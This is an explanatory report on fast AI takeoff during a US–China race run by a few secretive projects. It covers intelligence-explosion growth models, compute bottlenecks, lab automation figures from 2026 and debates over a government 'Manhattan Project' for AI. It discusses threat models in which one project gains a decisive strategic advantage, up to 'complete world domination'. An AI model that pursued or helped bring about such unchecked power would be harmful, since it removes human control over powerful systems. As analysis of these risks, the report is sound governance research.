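# Fast AI Takeoff in an Arms Race with Centralised, Compartmentalised Development

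## What is meant by a fast takeoff in a race run through a few closed projects?

AI governance researchers use this scenario to think about how advanced AI might arrive. In it, AI systems become good enough to do the research that produces better AI systems, and their ability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it within months. This happens while states and companies are racing one another. A few organisations do the leading work and keep much of it secret, some of it even from their own staff.

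That description combines four conditions: rapid progress driven by AI itself, a race, centralisation and compartmentalisation. Each can occur without the others, though people often talk as if they always occurred together. An argument that depends on only one of them (say, that secrecy makes for bad research) can therefore hold without the other three.

### What the projects build

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a thief who copies that one file gets the product of all that work. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, and their models are called "open-weight".

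Training and running a model takes compute, which means both the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs. Calculation is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, considers Grok 3 the largest training run completed in 2024, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. The paper also notes that a few writers think AGI is already here, so a date for AGI's arrival means little without a definition of the term.

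### The four conditions

**Rapid, AI-driven progress.** The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less, too short for laws and institutions to adapt while it happens. People usually imagine this happening through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of advances fit into months or less. AI can help with AI research without causing a fast takeoff. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to build its successors, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The Centre for Future Generations counts AI research as automated once AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. Its marker for a "discontinuous take-off" is a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence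 in less than a month, which might never follow the threefold speed-up.

Two or more parties are in a **race** when each tries to reach some level of AI first because it fears what will follow if another does. The front-runner's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current ability. The word "race" is used both for companies competing for customers and for states competing for security. The Centre for Future Generations uses a strict definition of a race between states, in which the American and Chinese governments must both have launched big projects, with more than $10 billion of investment, nationalisation or far-reaching partnerships with companies, in pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever holds such an advantage is superior enough to impose their will on all rivals.

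**Centralisation** is the concentration of frontier development (building the most capable models of the day) in one or a few organisations. It can happen without a government order, because most would-be competitors drop out if a training run costs enough. When a government runs or directs the work, either in one merged programme or through chosen companies, it is a national project.

**Compartmentalisation** means that the organisation divides its work so that each person or team knows only what its own task requires. This keeps information from insiders as well as outsiders. In one storyline in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, 200 trusted employees and officials know about a secret American programme, while their colleagues at the same companies hear vague lies.

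AI companies already practise a milder kind of closure called internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before or instead of public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists three later models whose developers seem to have used them internally first: GPT-5.5 at OpenAI, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at Anthropic. The practice may become more common. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. One interviewee described a middle course, in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models that learned from it.

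Each condition can occur without the others. A takeoff could be fast in an open field, with many developers publishing weights and building on one another's work. The race to build nuclear weapons was slow, and it was run by secret programmes. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates the first fission bomb to 1945 for the United States, 1949 for the Soviet Union, 1952 for Britain, 1960 for France and 1964 for China. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, is centralised but has very little secrecy, since it houses its field's biggest machine and publishes the results. Compartmentalisation also occurs without centralisation, as many firms in crowded markets hide a new product from most of their own staff.

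However, the Centre for Future Generations does not treat the conditions as fully independent. Its researchers excluded every scenario with an arms race but no automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a national-security priority without the explosive gains that automation brings. This seems too strict. Governments can race towards something they only expect, and a US congressional commission recommended a crash programme for AGI in 2024.

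### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of this idea is the takeoff, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord's 2026 paper points out that the argument implicitly relies on repetition, with each better machine designing a better one still.

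The argument doesn't specify a speed, since each round of design might take a week or a decade, and it doesn't guarantee that every round gains as much as the last. (Whether better AI speeds up research faster than new ideas become harder to find is a question with its own mathematics.) It also doesn't involve states or rivals. Good did write with some urgency, however, that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", as quoted in the collection at organism.earth. In the better-known passage, in the version on Bookmate, he calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

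In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether a single project could get so far ahead of its rivals that it dictates the future. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for "complete world domination" and said the outcome depends on the gap between the leading project and the next. In past technological races, that gap was a few months to a few years.

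Such gaps are often harmless at ordinary speeds, but faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in ability. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If their systems' ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times ahead. This is how Bostrom connects speed and racing. In the chapter, he also anticipated centralisation, suggesting that large powers that saw an intelligence explosion coming might want to monitor the projects or take control of them.

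The researcher Paul Christiano contributed a dissenting view to Grace's post, arguing that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so it normally sells or leases the tool and others catch up. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which is conceivable but unlikely. The burden therefore seems to be on anyone who expects a decisive advantage from AI to explain why AI is unusual. The 10,000-fold estimate has held up less well because it depends on the budget. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same output. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) responded to the broader view that growth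 would be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and that coalitions would form to offset any front-runner, arguing from historical analogies that even a gradual takeoff could leave one party dominant.

The atomic bomb is the usual comparison. It partly fits, because scientists in several countries knew beforehand what the technology would mean, all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one, and spies carried much of the American and British work to Moscow. But Ord notes in a history of the bomb that the world of 2022 was not on the brink of total war, AI is not in itself a weapon, and companies rather than national programmes might do the work, so "we hopefully will not have the same arms-race dynamic".

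That hope was short-lived. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replied that the same premises would have predicted crash programmes for other technologies, which never happened. Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues record that by September 2026 President Donald Trump had declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The developers had adopted the language too. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, discusses AI in terms of deterrence, national power and the projection of force.

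### Where the scenario sits among the alternatives

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the full set of storylines from the Centre for Future Generations, places five possible futures on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. It describes these placements as approximate.

| Storyline | Speed | Who builds the leading systems | Rivalry and secrecy |
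|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Gradual, then stalling | Many developers, with small open models everywhere | Talk of an arms race fades |
| Big AI | Moderate | Five American companies | Commercial rivalry; the best models stay closed |
| Diplomacy | Fast, until governments slow it | Leading American and Chinese companies | Governments restrain the race after an accident |
| Arms race | Fast | One state-backed effort in each country | Secret projects, with no way to check on the other side |
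| Take-off | Fastest | Several developers with state support | A race, with many open-weight releases |

On the map, a fast takeoff run through a few closed projects belongs in the corner where progress is fast and development is concentrated. *Arms race* is closest to it, though *Take-off* is the better guide to the speed. The map quickly shows what would have to change to reach a different future. However, "concentrated" is ambiguous in *Arms race*, because each country has only one programme but there are two worldwide. Neither axis measures rivalry or secrecy, so an international laboratory that publishes everything could occupy the same spot as a secret weapons programme.

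Adding more dimensions would fix that, but the map would become too complicated to keep in mind. The Centre's researchers began with nine yes-or-no parameters, which allow 512 combinations, then discarded some and merged others to reach a readable set. The British government's foresight team used six "critical uncertainties" for the five futures in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. The Centre deliberately did not assign likelihoods to its scenarios, so a future's place on the map is not evidence that it is probable.

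### Do the conditions feed one another?

The full scenario is worth studying because its four conditions may bring each other about. If they were unrelated, all four would occur together only by unlucky coincidence. A developer in a race has reason to hide its work, because anything it publishes shortens its lead. Rivals who cannot see the work may assume the worst, speed up and hide their own. International-relations scholars call the general pattern a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. AI may be especially prone to it because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles. A fast takeoff would strengthen this cycle by making each month of lead matter more.

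Ord recounts that in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappearing from the journals, and worked out that the United States must be building a nuclear bomb. Fear of a German bomb was a key motive for the American and British programmes, yet neither country appears to have done much spying to find out how far the Germans had got.

But information also drove the race for the bomb, and tighter secrecy might have slowed it. One of the most valuable secrets of the period was that a bomb was feasible, since governments hesitated to pour money into something that might never work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again straight after Hiroshima proved that one was possible.

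The loop is a hypothesis, and parts of it can be checked. If it is right, developers should publish less as rivalry sharpens, and when a laboratory goes quiet, its rivals should raise their estimates of its capabilities and spend more. The hypothesis would look weak if companies turned out to close their work mainly for commercial reasons, which would apply with or without a foreign rival, or if the secrets got out anyway. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named several reasons secrets might get out, including the pressure to sell, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting about what the models can do.

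## How fast could AI improve once AI does the research?

The speed of improvement depends on the loop that Good described, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. AI companies already use their models this way. People disagree about whether each round will be quicker than the last, and how long any such speedup would continue.

### The loop, step by step

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of AI, breaks a round of research into steps: thinking of an improvement, writing tests to judge it, building the software to try it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and adding the ideas that worked to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole round. AI can take over these steps one by one, and when a round produces a better model, the company can use it for the same steps almost immediately.

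The workforce also grows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI systems one company could run as researchers. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and on one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. That gives 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. However, the estimate uses all the compute OpenAI has for running its models, including what now serves customers, and assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's models.

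Most work on this question focuses on software, meaning algorithms, data and code. Better chips also speed up AI progress, but designing and manufacturing them takes years, whereas a company can use better software immediately and without buying new hardware.

### A model of the loop

Economists who study the loop mostly start from a model of how research drives economic growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

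dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

λ measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, the same team's percentage gain shrinks as A rises and the easy improvements run out.

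Once AI does all the research, L is no longer a headcount. It equals C · A, where C is the compute devoted to research, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, g rises over time when λ is bigger than β and falls when it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β that A has in the first equation after the substitution. Call that m. It is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, but an m of 1.3 and an r of 1.3 mean different things.)

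The model also gives the rate at which progress accelerates. Since A grows at rate g, g grows at rate (λ−β)g. Solving that equation gives 1/g(t) = 1/g₀ − (λ−β)t, where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Setting g = 10g₀ shows that progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start after 0.9/((λ−β)g₀) years.

Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, so that g₀ is about 1.1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the pace of progress reaches ten times its initial level after about 4.1 years. With λ = 1 and β = 0.67, it takes about 2.5 years. Both pairs have an r of 1.5, so r determines whether progress accelerates but not how soon. By the time the pace is tenfold, efficiency has risen 100,000-fold in the slower example and about 1,000-fold in the quicker one, which might be more than the software can improve. If β were 0.8 in the slower example, r would be 0.75 and the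 pace would halve in about four and a half years.

Neither example is a fast takeoff yet, but handing research over to a huge AI workforce would probably also cause a one-off jump in the pace of progress. If that jump is fivefold, the pace only has to double once more to reach ten times the original, which takes about five and a half months in the slower example and just over three in the faster one. The size of the jump may therefore matter more than r for the first year or so.

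### Estimates of r and of the speed

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared growth in the number of people publishing in a subfield of AI with growth in that subfield's software efficiency. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain, and only one of the three 90% intervals is entirely above 1. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research effort, because researchers in each subfield also use ideas from related ones.

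Chan and colleagues estimated the speed by averaging the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assuming that efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as it is now, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The λ of 1.40 is suspect because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work. Ord's version of the model doesn't allow λ above 1. The formula above gives about 15 months for these inputs (Chan and colleagues get 17 because they round up to whole doublings and start a little slower). With the same r, it gives 21 months if λ is 1 and nearly three years if λ is 0.6.

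Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, adds the initial jump and an upper limit on how good software can get. Their starting point is the day a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They then simulated what follows, drawing each input at random from a range:

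| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year or less, and about a 20% chance for ten years of progress. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here means what the field recently gained in a year from software and extra compute together, while the simulated gains come from software alone. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT.

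Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers, which seems right given how they reached their median r. They began with 1.4, from data on computer vision. They doubled it because better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper, raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, then cut it in stages to 1.2 because compute would stop growing and ideas would run out. Each adjustment is sensible, but several are guesses, and the final estimate could easily have been below 1. In their simulations, the company also never pauses to understand its new systems or check that they are safe.

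### Would compute hold it back?

AI research requires training models to find out what works. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much a shortage of chips would slow research depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for the shortage, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps the pace of research however many researchers there are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from how the mix of compute and staff at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to salaries.

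They got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. When they treated it as a single pool, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. The elasticity was statistically indistinguishable from zero when they counted only experiments close in size to the largest models. If it is zero, adding researchers without more of these experiments would achieve nothing, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

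Neither result is strong evidence. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. It also assumes that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio that comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second result most, because a constant ratio means the number of large experiments never changed.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers how fast research could go if a company had unlimited superintelligent labour but only today's chips. An elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, implies a ceiling of about six times the current pace. Davidson, who also wrote this note, finds any ceiling below ten implausible. AI researchers with endless labour could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and tune every part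 of the system, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.

Davidson's best evidence is that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even as the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute. This counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck. But the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years, so a growing scarcity of experiments may have slowed researchers down without visibly slowing overall progress.

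In the middle case, the elasticity is exactly 1. Compute then imposes no ceiling, but extra labour adds less, so r is multiplied by labour's share of the research input. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, which would cut their own estimates of r by a factor of three, to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden used a compute share of one-half.

Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite the compute bottleneck. This is lower than the 60% above partly because the bar is higher. Effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) would have to rise 100,000-fold in under a year, an increase that would take roughly five years at the recent pace. The compute bottleneck seems to be the strongest reason to expect a slower takeoff, and someone with access to a large company's experimental records could probably settle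 much of the argument.

### Tasks that AI cannot do, and data it does not have

The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can do the work of one strong researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer-science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

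An intelligence explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the research is still held up by the tasks that humans have to do. If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

Tadepalli measured capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that only humans could still do. For an explosion, the returns on capability and efficiency each have to exceed 1. The central estimates are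 3.45 and 1.07, respectively.

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The paper says this isn't a 49% chance of an explosion, and the model leaves out compute for experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations, so the cost of running AI at a given level of ability may be a better warning sign than the difficulty of the tasks it can do, which is what people tend to watch.

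Estimates of that cost trend differ by more than a factor of ten. Falling prices for open-weight models suggest that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A study that retrained older designs found that most gains between 2012 and 2023 appeared only at larger scales, and the rest came to about 9% a year. The low figure matters here because compute is fixed in a software explosion, so gains that depend on larger training runs would be harder to get.

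A shortage of data could also limit progress. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. Companies increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which works well for mathematics and code. It should also work for much of AI research, since an AI can change a program and quickly measure whether it runs faster. It works less well in biology, where results come from slow experiments. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at programming but much less capable in other fields, at least for a while.

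### How long is each trip round the loop?

In the equations above, every improvement reaches the AI workforce instantly, but a large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time it takes to complete the loop once the "generation time", and shows that it changes what kind of growth is possible.

Whenever r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date in the standard model, after about 4.6 years in the slower example and 2.7 in the quicker one. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In a simple version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. This requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. Ord proves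 that if rounds have any minimum length, there is no singularity, because only finitely many can happen before a given date and each adds a finite amount, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would accelerate until the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Some rounds are already short. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those gains would probably soon run out without a change to the model itself. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, or make the run more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

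Long training runs would slow AI progress mainly once it was already fast. If a company upgrades its AI workforce once every three months and the pace of progress stays constant in between, the tenfold pace in the quicker example arrives after two and three-quarter years instead of two and a half. If automation begins with a fivefold jump, the same three-month delay doubles the wait, from three months to six.

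### What the laboratories reported in 2026

By mid-August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, up from less than one before June. The company announced it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and said it was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. But more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected its overall progress to lag behind these figures.

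OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents had finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) pointed out that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the coding tasks for inference (running finished models). This weakness matters because cheaper inference would enlarge the AI workforce.

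According to Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues quote, AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in March and 26% in August. This rise need not mean a large speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people moved to the other 74%, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, assuming every task is needed in fixed proportion. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can replace another, the limit would be about 2.2 times. At 80% automation, the two limits would be 5 and about 60 times. A laboratory could therefore automate much of its research with little speed-up, then speed up sharply as it automated the last tasks.

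This may be why Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true if ideas keep getting harder to find, because the laboratory would then need more and more help just to keep up its old pace.

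Chan and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, judged in September that the productivity gains were still too small to start an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. Forecasters interpret the same evidence very differently. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, while the AI Futures Project expected AI to match the best AI researchers in 2027. The laboratories' data aren't yet enough to settle the disagreement, because the companies mostly measure how much work AI does and seldom measure how much faster the models improve as a result.

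### What acceleration does to a six-month lead

Suppose a rival follows the leader along the path of the quicker example, exactly six months behind. Six months in, the leader's software is about 1.8 times as efficient as the rival's. By the time the leader's software is improving at ten times the original pace, it is about 23 times as efficient as the rival's, a gap that would take nearly three years to close at the original pace.

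An initial jump would open the gap between the leading company and its competitors sooner. On Forethought's figures, there is about a 40% chance that a company with fully automated research would make at least three years of progress in four months. In that case, a competitor that automated its research four months later would face systems three years ahead of its own.

A 23-fold gap in efficiency can't be read as a 23-fold gap in ability, though, because Ord points out that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and steady on another. The leader would clearly be more capable, but nobody can say from these models what it could do that its rival couldn't.

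The gap might also be temporary. If the leader's software reaches a limit, a rival on the same path reaches it six months later and catches up. The lead then matters only for what the leader does with it before that happens.

A rival can make up for lost time with more chips, because extra compute speeds up every round. In both examples, a rival that starts six months behind and learns nothing from the leader would still overtake it with just over a fifth more compute than the leader has. Once the leader is five times as fast as it was at the start, the rival would need about twice the leader's compute.

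## Why would a race put advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or a state?

A rival can make up for a late start with extra chips, so a company that wants to stay ahead has to keep buying them, and few companies can afford to. Besides cost, three other pressures favour centralisation: the advantage of using one's best model to build the next, the need for security that only a state can provide, and governments' wish to control a military asset. Cost and AI-driven research mostly produce a few big companies, while security and military value give a state reasons to step in, though people often combine all four into a single case for a "Manhattan Project for AI".

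### How the field narrows to a few companies

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that the two or three largest developers would each use 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% in early 2025. The combined share of smaller American owners of AI chips would fall from 18% to 9%. The world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so the leader's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

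These are forecasts from April 2025. The reasoning behind them doesn't depend on a government or a foreign enemy. The chip industry has already become concentrated in the same way, and according to Dean, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for its part of AI-chip production.

AI-driven research also favours concentration, because the company with the best internal model gets its next one sooner. The advantage is smaller if the company sells access to that model, because competitors can then use it for their own research, though they would still need compute to test the ideas it gave them. Dean expected the leading company to spend 35% of its compute on experiments run by AI researchers and another 20% on generating training data, compared with 20% on serving customers. A company without enough compute for those experiments gets much less out of a good model. If the leader's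 advantage is large enough, it could leave one leading company instead of three.

A race strengthens both pressures, but so does ordinary commercial competition. The lead held by a handful of American companies is therefore weak evidence of an arms race.

A government would need a further reason to control AI development itself. Training runs might become too expensive for private investors. Otherwise, the government would have to believe that a model is worth stealing or using in war, and both beliefs depend heavily on having a rival.

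### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

The best-known argument for state control is *The Project*, another chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. It predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner says he is describing what will happen, whether or not it is good, but he also gives five reasons why the government should be in charge.

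Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military value. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, which would make building it a defence project no matter who owned the company. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* agrees that AI will matter enormously to armies but denies that this leads to state control. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet the government never locked down the electricity industry. It buys openly available inputs and keeps secret the last few steps that turn them into a weapon. If an AI model also needs military data, tools and context before it is much use in war, the government can guard those and leave the model to the market.

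The strength of this objection depends on how much someone has to add to the model. It is a good objection for AI that resembles a raw material, but a weaker one for a superintelligence that could work out the last few steps itself, because whoever stole the weights would then have most of the weapon.

Aschenbrenner also worries about who would command advanced AI. Democracies put armies under elected governments, and he doesn't want "a random CEO" to command something more powerful than an army. Courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas he says the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

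Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, shares the worry about company heads, who make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. But she points out that American nuclear weapons have a similar problem. The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Moving AI from a chief executive to a president would therefore not add a second decision-maker unless Congress required one. Aschenbrenner does suggest that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since Congress as a whole knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project. (Whether one project is safer than several is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

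He thinks security alone is almost enough to settle the matter. If stealing the weights became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, a private company probably couldn't stop it without extreme vetting, constant monitoring, guarded data centres and help from American intelligence agencies. However, this is a reason for the state to protect the work, not necessarily to direct it. Defence contractors have long kept military secrets under government rules while remaining private companies.

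Heavy security could also damage the project it is meant to protect, because researchers might resign rather than work under guard. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't easily write down. A government that seized a lab's buildings and chips would still lose the judgement of the researchers who left.

Aschenbrenner argues that competing companies would rush through an intelligence explosion, while a single project could use some of its lead to make its systems safe. He considers regulation too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. This argument for centralisation therefore depends on a fast takeoff, and he concedes that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. He also says he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. Even if American companies merged,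 the race with China would continue and limit how much of its lead the project would be willing to give up for safety.

Finally, he wants the project to reach superintelligence before authoritarian states do and then stop the technology from spreading. He would bring in allies through something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work. He would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects.

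The history of the atomic bomb is weaker support for a sprint than it looks. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a sprint for a German bomb in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a weapon would take three to four years. From then on, the United States was racing an opponent that had mostly dropped out. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that nobody in Washington knew this at the time, but that is at least as good a reason to invest in finding out what a rival is doing as to start a sprint.

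Even if all five premises hold, calling the project "inevitable" is a strong claim. Aschenbrenner compares AI to COVID, when the American government ignored the threat for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars almost at once. He also allows the project to take many forms, including a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, or a nominally "voluntary" merger. If a large defence contract counts, the prediction is fairly safe but gives little information about who makes the decisions.

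*Soft Nationalization* predicts that the US government will add policy controls one at a time as its security concerns grow, with total nationalisation as a last resort. It calls the idea of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive" for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding. Gradual control seems more likely than a sudden takeover, because each measure costs less than owning the companies and the government can stop when it has the control it wants. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as already on this path.

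### How far does the nuclear analogy go?

Much of this argument relies on comparing AI with the atomic bomb, but the biggest difference between them is who started the work. Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary, argues that governments are too late to monopolise AI. He notes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that private companies employ the main researchers, own the intellectual property and make the investments, which was not true of nuclear fission in the 1940s.

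The historian Adam Tooze thinks comparing the AI race to the Manhattan Project is too comforting. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not a modern Manhattan Project", 2026), he argues that the comparison creates both urgency and reassurance. It implies a serious public effort, he says, but the technology grew out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms.

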